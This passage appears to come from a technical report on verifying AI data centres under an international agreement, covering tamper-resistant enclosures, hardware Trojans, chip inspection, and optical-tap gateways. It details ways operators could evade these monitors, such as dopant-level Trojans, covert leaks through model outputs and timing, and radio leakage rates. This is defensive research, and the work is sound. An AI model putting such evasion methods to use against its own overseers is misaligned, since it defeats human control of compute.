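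Operators have good reason to fear these mechanisms. If one enclosure in 1,000 raised a false alarm each year, a site with 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 of them a year. Enclosing only the network card would be less dangerous and make cooling easier, but it would leave the connection between the card and the accelerator exposed.

FIPS 140, an American government standard for cryptographic devices, is one measure of physical protection. At level 4, the highest, a device must detect attempts to penetrate it from any direction and respond by erasing its secrets. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with this rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but their makers reveal little about how they work. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

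A good enclosure also cannot make up for faulty logic. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at the University of Cambridge extracted keys from an IBM 4758, whose hardware had the top rating. They exploited weaknesses in the device's ordinary software commands, so they did not have to open it.

### Checking what the factory made

An enclosure doesn't protect against a chip that was compromised before it was put inside. Takshashila Institution's *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* identifies three stages at which someone could add a hidden function. Designers may buy a malicious circuit block or use compromised design software. The factory may alter the patterns it prints on the silicon. The company that packages and tests the chips may also interfere. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of hardware Trojans, which are malicious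 changes to a chip's circuits, mainly in early design and manufacture.

Some Trojans add no circuits. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues changed only the dopants of existing transistors, the impurities that determine how each region of silicon conducts electricity, and all the wiring of the altered chip looked legitimate (summarised in Firmware Security's *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, 2018).

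One of their examples weakened a random number generator, but the generator still passed its own tests. A monitoring card with this flaw would encrypt traffic normally, but with keys that an attacker could guess. If only 32 bits of each key were unpredictable, a computer that tried a billion keys per second would find the key in at most 4.3 seconds. Other researchers later showed that a laboratory can find these Trojans by looking for the changed dopants with an electron microscope.

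Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* divides chip inspection into several problems. Inspectors have to establish whether they can trust keys embedded in the chip, find a reliable reference design, and compare the chip with it. They then have to convince people who did not do the inspection. Rival states would probably each need their own laboratory, and both would need the chip's complete layout.

The best public test of such comparisons is a 2023 experiment by Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany. One team made 40 small changes to the designs of four chips, and another looked for them by comparing electron microscope images of the real chips with the layouts. The second team found 37 and missed three, all in the most modern chip, which used 28-nanometre technology. It also raised about 500 false alarms among roughly 1.5 million basic circuits.

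Current AI accelerators have much smaller features, which makes them harder to inspect. A simple logging circuit could use an older technology, but the fast transceivers on an 800-gigabit card generally need a newer one.

These scans destroy the chip, because the laboratory strips it layer by layer. If the factory altered every chip, one accurate scan would reveal it. If it altered 1%, the laboratory would have to scan, and so destroy, 299 chips for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. NIST (2026) describes a non-destructive alternative, presented by Effendi Leobandung of IBM, that uses data collected during manufacture to detect tampering. This method might cover many more chips, but the verifier would need assurance that the factory had not falsified the data.

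*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available protections from design through manufacture and concludes that none is sufficient alone. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists threats including malicious circuit blocks from other companies, changed dopants, and the substitution of one die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) for another inside the package.

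One check cannot replace another, because each can miss some kinds of tampering. If the reference design already contains a malicious block, a chip built from it will still match the design under a microscope. A laboratory that photographs only the wiring can miss changed dopants. A packaging company can substitute a die after inspectors have approved the silicon from the factory. A software update cannot repair any of these problems.

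Ilhan and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of protection, with the strictest checks for chips whose compromise would do the most harm. A monitoring chip would need the strictest checks, since an entire agreement could depend on it. They also propose neutral verification authorities and ways for companies to share evidence without revealing trade secrets, but rival states may find it as hard to agree on an authority as on a chip. Cankaya and colleagues argue for optical taps and other designs that need no jointly trusted processor, because such a processor is hard to verify.

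### Using FPGAs or several manufacturers

An FPGA makes it harder for a factory to plan an attack, because the parties load the monitoring circuit after the chip is made. The factory produces a regular grid of programmable cells without knowing which ones will hold the key or the counter. Petrie and Aarne add that the regular structure may be easier to inspect, and that loading different layouts of the same logic would make many Trojans impractical.

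The factory could still tamper with the fixed circuits that load the configuration, and these circuits can also contain accidental flaws. In 2020, researchers in Germany found a way to decrypt and alter the configurations of a widely used series of Xilinx FPGAs. The flaw was in the silicon, so an update could not completely fix existing chips.

Another option is to buy processors from three manufacturers, give them the same inputs, and accept the answer that at least two agree on. Suppose each manufacturer's chip has an independent 10% chance of being compromised. The probability that at least two are compromised is

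3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Voting therefore makes false reports much less likely. But it makes leaks more likely, because every processor has access to the data and a single compromised one can leak it. The probability that at least one of the three is compromised is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The processors also need to run different programs, since three copies of the same faulty code will produce the same wrong answer. The circuit that counts the votes must be trustworthy too.

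Petrie and Aarne warn that using several processors may make sabotage easier. If three processors all had to agree before an accelerator could run, the manufacturer of any one of them could stop it from running.

### Updatable rules and fixed proofs

Petrie and Aarne want the rules to be updatable, but they also want outsiders to be able to verify that the system works as expected. These aims conflict because, while it may be possible to prove a few thousand lines of fixed code correct, nobody can prove today that every future rule will be correct.

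Baker and colleagues expect security mechanisms built into AI chips to have unfixable flaws, especially if the mechanisms are complex or change over time. They think a major effort might overcome this, but they see an advantage in separate verification hardware because designers can specialise it for the job. A network card is separate from the accelerator, but a programmable one could be complex enough to have similar problems.

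Hardware that has only one job can be much simpler. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding many small security blocks to an accelerator. Each block checks the signature on a licence and uses a new random number to prevent the owner from reusing an old licence. Such a block would be a good candidate for a formal proof of correctness, but it could not check whether a training run had complied with a rule.

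A monitoring card could combine the two approaches. A small fixed core would hash and count traffic, protect the keys, sign reports and check approvals for updates. A separate rule program, which the parties could replace, would read the core's records and check whether the operator had complied. The core would let this program return a verdict but not change a record or send anything else.

The parties could then prove the most important properties without knowing what the future rules will be. Suppose the rule program is allowed to report only one bit per hour, "passed" or "failed". Even a malicious program could leak only 24 bits a day through its verdicts, far less than the byte counter could through its hourly reports. The program could give false verdicts, but the verifier could later check them against the log.

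This protection is weaker if a verdict can stop a training run, because a faulty rule could then halt an honest operator's cluster even if the core worked correctly. The parties could limit the damage by building a one-day delay into the core so that both sides can examine a stop order before it takes effect, but this would also give a dishonest operator another day to train.

A proof covers one exact version of a design. How much of it survives an update depends on what changes:

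| Change | Existing proof of the core | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| A setting within an agreed range | Still valid if it covers the whole range | Attestation must report the new setting |
| A new rule program | Still valid if it allows for any possible program | The parties must examine the new rule and its hash |
| New firmware or FPGA circuits in the core | The parties must redo the affected parts | The parties must rebuild the code and update the expected hash |
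| A new chip | The parties must redo the parts that depend on its design | Laboratories must inspect new samples |

The work of updating a proof can be out of proportion to the size of the code change. The seL4 team took a day to add a function that combined several existing ones, and less than a person-week to update the proof. Another change affected less than 5% of the code, but updating the proof took about a person-year because many parts of it relied on assumptions that the change had made false.

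A security flaw in the core would leave little time to prove a correction. If the correction took a week to write and three months to prove, the parties would have to choose between running a known flaw and running unproved code. They could test the correction and accept it temporarily, with an expiry date in case nobody finished the proof. They should face this choice less often if the core is smaller.

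### Why the operator also needs proof

A dispute between China and NVIDIA shows how hard it is to settle doubts about a closed chip. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market under American export limits. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking in exported chips, the idea behind the Chip Security Act, and claimed that American experts considered NVIDIA's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and its chief security officer later argued that adding them would help hackers.

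The regulator published no technical evidence for its suspicions, and NVIDIA did not publish the complete design and firmware that outsiders would need to test its denial. Petrie and Aarne cite a source that describes one processor on NVIDIA's accelerators as having full access to the chip, including the circuits that control its memory. A hidden function in that processor could therefore do great harm, although the access is not evidence of a backdoor.

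A monitoring card would probably arouse more suspicion than the H20, because it would openly contain secret keys, accept updates and report to a foreign party. The operator needs evidence for the same four claims as the verifier, but about what the card releases. The specification must forbid the card from releasing anything except the agreed reports, and the code, the running device and the finished chip must all conform to it. The operator should therefore be able to compile the code and scan sample chips too. If both sides choose the samples at random from the same delivery, neither can set aside specially prepared cards for inspection.

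A clean inspection does not protect the operator from a malicious update later. Requiring several parties to sign each update helps, but they might secretly sign one meant for a single country. The parties could keep a public list of the hashes of all updates and design the core to reject any update whose hash is not on it. A secretly signed update would then need its hash on the list, where the operator could see it before installing the update.

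Even if the chip is compromised, the operator can inspect and limit the reports that leave its building. A hidden shutdown function is harder to guard against, because it might need only a short incoming message, or a date the factory built into the circuits, to trigger it.

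## Monitoring with optical taps instead of a trusted card

A hidden function in a monitoring chip can leak very little data if the operator sees every bit the chip sends out. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose a design, the Secure Gateway Device, in which each side brings equipment that only it trusts and lets the other side watch what that equipment does. The design develops a suggestion by Baker and colleagues, who included network taps among their six layers of verification.

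The design depends on passive splitters, which copy the light in an optical fibre. Manufacturers make the simplest kind by fusing the glass cores of two fibres so that part of the light in one crosses into the other. The splitter has no circuits in which to hide a Trojan. In his overview of a complete verification system, Cankaya suggests that both sides examine splitters under a microscope and take some to a laboratory at short notice. By contrast, he says, arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for inspecting nuclear weapons, and failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips.

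### How the Secure Gateway Device works

The device sits on the data centre's links to the outside world, just inside the point where the operator decrypts internet traffic, so it handles readable data. A large site would probably need many devices, perhaps one for every few thousand accelerators. The accelerators must have no other connection to the outside.

Suppose a user has asked a chatbot a question and the answer is on its way out:

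1. Before the answer arrives, the operator's and verifier's equipment jointly generate a supply of random numbers.
2. A component known as an active warden overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the sender could otherwise fill in freely. It uses the random numbers, or a fixed value such as zero where the network allows one.
3. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information their timing could carry.
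4. The verifier's hash processor hashes the contents of an agreed number of packets, leaving out the headers, and sends only the hash towards the verifier.
5. The operator's "re-timer" converts the light carrying the hash into an electrical signal and sends it out again as new light, on its own schedule. This removes anything the hash processor might have hidden in the timing or the light.
6. One splitter gives the operator a copy of every hash. Another gives the hash processor a copy of what the re-timer sent, so that it can check that the operator changed nothing.

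Users' questions take the same route in reverse.

The random numbers have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess some of these header values could hijack a connection. But if one side chose them, it could use them to carry a hidden message. Each side's device therefore picks a number and sends the other a commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it. Once both commitments have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers and compare them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the operator picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side picked at random.

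Overwriting a header field would normally break the connection, because the reply would come back with the new value, so the warden keeps a table of the original values and translates each reply. The table takes about 200 bytes per connection, or 40 megabytes for 200,000 simultaneous connections. Holding the packets adds 10 to 100 milliseconds of delay, roughly the time a model needs to produce a few words. A chatbot's users would barely notice this, but accelerators exchanging gradients could not work efficiently with it.

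The device also has to hash enough text at a time to stop the verifier from guessing the data behind a hash. With a single token per hash, there would be only about 200,000 possibilities. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as the best Bitcoin-mining hardware could test 5.2 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month. If about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point in a sentence, that is enough to guess nearly seven tokens in a row. To make guessing impractical, they recommend using at least ten tokens per message or hashing about 100 packets together.

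### Where watching can replace proof

No single processor in this design needs the trust of both sides, because each one's output goes to somebody who can check it:

| Part | What could go wrong | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's hash processor | It sends stolen data disguised as hashes | The operator, by recalculating every hash |
| Operator's re-timer | It alters or drops hashes | The verifier's hash processor, from its copy of the output |
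| Active warden | It puts a hidden message in the headers | Both sides, by comparing the headers with the agreed random numbers |
| Either side's random number generator | It produces predictable numbers | Possibly nobody, but the other side's numbers keep the result random |

The operator needs to check only the packets the hash processor actually received, whereas a mathematical proof would have to cover every packet it could receive. The operator can run this check on any computer it trusts. It doesn't matter to the operator whether a false hash came from faulty code, altered firmware or a changed transistor. Checking the packets can therefore replace much of the evidence about the code, the running device and the chip. It cannot replace a review of the specification, because if the agreed rules had a gap, like the one for incomplete blocks, both sides would still calculate the same hashes.

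The splitters protect the verifier less, because it does not have the data and cannot recalculate the hashes. It relies on its own hash processor, which sits in the operator's building and handles packets the operator has chosen. If the operator took over the processor, the splitters would only give the operator copies of its own false hashes. The verifier therefore still needs the kinds of evidence described in the previous section. But since only the verifier has to trust the processor, it could make the processor in its own country. Cankaya also proposes using several devices from different supply chains and keeping their logic fixed, so that they never interpret the contents of a packet.

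Building hardware that even one side can trust is hard. An optical link needs a complex signal processor to turn light into bits, and Cankaya writes that securing the supply of such parts takes years, even for a national security agency. The warden is also more complicated than the hash processor because it has to follow every connection. Cankaya and colleagues expect much of this work to run as software on ordinary packet processors. Both sides can check whether the warden filled in the headers correctly, but that check does not keep traffic moving if the warden crashes.

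Watching traffic also detects a leak only after it has begun. A malicious hash processor could replace one hash with 32 stolen bytes, enough for an encryption key. The operator would discover this by recalculating the hash, but the key would already have leaked unless the re-timer had held those bytes until the check finished.

Disputes may be hard to settle, because if the operator claims a hash is wrong and the verifier claims it is right, an outsider cannot tell from the disagreement alone whose equipment failed. Cankaya leaves open how either side could raise an alarm that a hostile state could not block or fake.

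### What the design takes for granted

The device works only if the operator has no other way to get data out. Guards, cameras and inspectors have to make sure that nobody adds a cable or carries out a disk, and sensors have to monitor for radio signals and sound. Cankaya aims to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second, because he considers it unrealistic to stop them entirely. The fastest radio leak he found in published experiments carried about 1,000 bits per second over three metres. Leaking a 140-gigabyte model at that rate would take 35 years, but a short answer of a few tens of kilobytes would take only minutes.

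Small leaks matter because the device only makes the results of hidden computing hard to get out, and does not prevent the computing itself. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could run a large secret job whose result is very short. They also place no limit on hidden instructions coming in, because users can write anything in their questions.

The device is designed mainly for inference, where questions and answers constantly cross the edge of the data centre. A training run could go on for weeks behind the device with hardly any outside traffic. The verifier would see the finished model leave and could demand an explanation for it, but would learn little about the training itself.

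The most serious remaining leak is through the model's answers. If the verifier reruns a model and gets slightly different results, it has to tolerate small differences, and the operator can hide information in them. At about 0.1 bits per token, a figure Cankaya and colleagues take from earlier research, a site with 200,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out the 140-gigabyte model in about eight hours. This is a worst case, in which every accelerator is busy and the operator controls every answer. An operator who disguised messages as hardware failures could send only about a kilobit per day at normal failure rates.

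Exact recomputation would close most of this leak. Cankaya and colleagues note that inference can already give bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same. They also cite software released in 2026 by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that gives the same results however many requests are processed together, supposedly with little loss of speed.

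The operator has to store everything the device hashes. For 100,000 accelerators producing 200 million tokens per second, with about 200 bytes of packaging around each token, Cankaya and colleagues estimate 1,260 petabytes per year. Hard drives for this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre, not including spare copies. Storing all the traffic among the accelerators in the earlier 16-rack example would fill the same space in five days. This difference in volume is the main reason to monitor the edge first.

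### Taps at the edge and taps inside the cluster

A verifier who wants to see training has to tap the links inside the cluster. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, compares the two choices for a group of 256 accelerators of the H100's generation. He treats storage separately, although some clusters carry it on the same network as users' traffic:

| | Edge of the data centre | Storage network | Scale-out network |
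|---|---|---|---|
| What a tap sees | Questions, answers and administrators' commands | Training data and models as they load, and saved copies | Gradients and other intermediate results |
| Traffic to allow for | 0.77 gigabits per second | About 3 terabits per second | Up to 205 terabits per second |
| What it can record | Everything | Hashes of everything | Random samples |
| Share of data-centre cost | Under 0.01% | 0.3–0.5% | 0.2–1.5% |
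| What it misses | Work that sends nothing out | Secret use of models already loaded | Traffic that stays inside a rack |

The edge figure covers only answers from a language model, and Cankaya had no measurements from a real data centre. He therefore also estimated the cost for a site with 200,000 accelerators and 100 times as much traffic. It would need about 150 FPGAs and 300 optical transceivers, which convert between electrical signals and light. These would cost $885,000, about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 1, an xAI data centre of that size.

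For the same site, optical taps inside the cluster would cost between $19 million and $140 million, if they cost 0.2–1.5% of the total. All these estimates cover only parts, not the guards, cameras and inspections that stop an operator from running a cable around the taps. The real price difference between taps at the edge and taps inside could therefore be smaller.

Nobody could store all the traffic on the scale-out network, so Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every fibre and connecting the splitters to an optical switch. The switch picks one of 256 fibres at random and passes its signal to an FPGA, which records a short sample. The operator can't predict which fibre comes next, so every transfer carries some risk of discovery. In Cankaya's example, the tap records 0.01% of the traffic.

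The samples are harder to handle than hashes. An operator cannot keep all its gradients and may be unable to reproduce them exactly, so Cankaya suggests that the tap store the samples themselves. The tap would then hold readable parts of the operator's training run, so the operator would have more to lose if somebody compromised the tap. The operator would also have to label each transfer with its job and training step, because otherwise the verifier would have to search the whole run for a match.

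Splitters can make links less reliable because they divert 5–10% of the light, and many short links inside a cluster have little light to spare. Cankaya expects even a 10% loss to cause a measurable rise in failures across a large site. Some links need new transceivers before a splitter will work, and these account for a large part of the upper cost estimate.

A splitter also cannot copy an electrical signal, so it cannot tap NVLink, which runs over copper cables inside a rack. Tapping NVLink would require changing the switches or inserting a device that receives and re-sends the signal. Cankaya thinks this would need the manufacturer's help and at least a year of preparation. Until then, taps will miss NVLink traffic, just as network cards do. He warns that one of NVIDIA's planned larger racks could train a frontier model by today's standards without using any outside link. Google's systems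 pose a similar problem, because more than 9,000 of its TPUs can work together before their traffic reaches an ordinary scale-out link.

Encryption causes few problems at the edge. Operators often decrypt users' traffic before it reaches the data centre, and where they use their own encryption inside, they can store the keys and hand them over for checking once a connection has ended. But confidential computing hides the keys even from the operator, so a tap would record data that nobody can decrypt later. In April 2026, Cankaya considered such encryption an exception inside AI clusters, but the Vera Rubin racks described earlier could make it more common. An operator might have to switch off a security feature to let its traffic be checked.

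Internal taps would also take longer to deploy. Cankaya's plan needs one optical switch for every 256 accelerators. He expects there to be the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2027, which would require about 390,000 switches. Manufacturers made around 10,000 such switches in 2023. He would start with taps at the edge, add them to the storage network over the following months, and extend them to the scale-out network over several years.

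### Recomputing the work in an isolated facility

In Cankaya's system overview, the isolated checking facility mentioned earlier, in the operator's data centre, checks whether the recorded traffic came from permitted work. The operator, the verifier and a third party each supply a computer for the facility, with different chips and software. The verifier chooses some hashes and sends them in through a data diode, an optical link that carries light in only one direction. The operator then supplies the matching data, and splitters send the same input to all three computers.

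Each computer reassembles the packets, checks them against the hashes, and reruns the model to see whether it gives the recorded answer. It then checks whether the agreed rules were followed, such as whether the model was on an approved list. The computers compare their verdicts, and a verdict leaves the facility only if the computers agree. On its way out, the verdict passes through a re-timer and splitters like those on the hash link.

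Rerunning a large model takes powerful accelerators, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Cankaya would put a small, simple computer in charge of each set of accelerators. This computer would give them the question and the model, but not the answer the operator claims to have produced. A function hidden in the accelerators would then have no claimed answer to copy, so the accelerators could match that answer only by doing the calculation.

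If the operator's data matches the hashes but the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the work, or something may have broken. If the three computers disagree, nothing leaves the facility and both sides investigate. A deliberate disagreement could still carry one bit of stolen information to the verifier, so Cankaya wants an agreed limit on how often the computers may disagree.

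The facility has to be more secure than the rest of the site because computers controlled by the verifier receive the operator's models and customers' data there, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. But it might fill only three racks, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that strictly partitioned sites with data diodes can already be built from proven technology. However, RAND designed these sites to protect models from hostile states, and it is harder to secure a site shared by two states that are hostile to each other.

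To rerun the work exactly, the facility needs to know the type of accelerator, the model's parameters, how the operator divided the model among accelerators, the software versions, and how many requests the accelerators processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has written an emulator that reproduces an accelerator's rounding errors on other hardware, and demonstrated it with Qwen3 4B, a small language model. He calls it a proof of concept and has not optimised its speed.

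Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the operator prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data, so the verifier's computers would never handle the operator's secret data. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 accelerators could complete about 10,800 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded on randomly chosen requests, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. But these proofs use whole numbers and do not reproduce an accelerator's rounding, so the results may not match the recorded ones exactly. Cankaya treats them as a backup plan until they improve.

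### What researchers have built

Cankaya and colleagues tested the Secure Gateway Device only in a Python simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, and a single 100-gigabit link is more than 2,500 times as fast. They expect a hardware demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. It could consist of one AI server, the device and a second server for checking.

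Some of the parts have worked at much higher speeds. Researchers at Rice University built an active warden for 100-gigabit links by reprogramming a network switch. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require a warden made from fixed FPGA circuits, which nobody had built when he wrote his overview. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 FPGA-based devices to copy and time-stamp its traffic so that regulators can later check what traders did. This shows that taps can run reliably where some users want to cheat, although the exchange does not have to worry that a foreign state has compromised its equipment.

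Hashing at full speed may be easier on an FPGA than on the processors in Amodo Design's benchmark. Cankaya calculates from published figures for a single hashing circuit that 12 such circuits would reach about 410 gigabits per second and use 13% of a mid-range FPGA. This still needs a test on live traffic. His *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people discussed such demonstrations. SmartNICs would be easier to experiment with than FPGAs but less secure, so an early prototype may well contain the kind of programmable card that the final system is supposed to avoid.

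Confidential computing starts from the accelerator, which can prove what code it is running. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes today's technologies of this kind as a patchwork and proposes extending them to a whole data centre. Tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access would cover the building. This would give a verifier more direct evidence about the work than traffic does, but the verifier would have to trust the accelerator's maker. The table compares it with taps and with a monitor on the network card, as in Petrie and Aarne's design:

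| | Monitor on the network card | Optical taps | Confidential computing on the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Traffic between racks, and samples of the accelerator's memory | All traffic at the edge, and samples from optical links inside | Which code and firmware the accelerator is running |
| What needs trust | The card's chip, firmware and maker, from both sides | Splitters and site monitoring, from both sides; each side also needs processors that it trusts itself | The accelerator's maker, keys and firmware, from both sides |
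| Whether it can block | Yes, by withholding keys or limiting bandwidth | Splitters cannot; the gateway is on the path and could, but the design uses it for recording | Yes, if the owner of the data withholds keys from unapproved code |
| Whether an operator can retrofit it | Yes, if the rack accepts another maker's card | Yes at the edge; some internal links need new transceivers, and copper links need the manufacturer's help | Only on accelerators that already support it |
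| How far it has come | Prototypes of single functions, such as TNIC and Amodo Design's bandwidth limiter | A software simulation of the gateway; splitters and ordinary taps are on sale | A commercial product, which VentureBeat reports covers a whole Vera Rubin rack |
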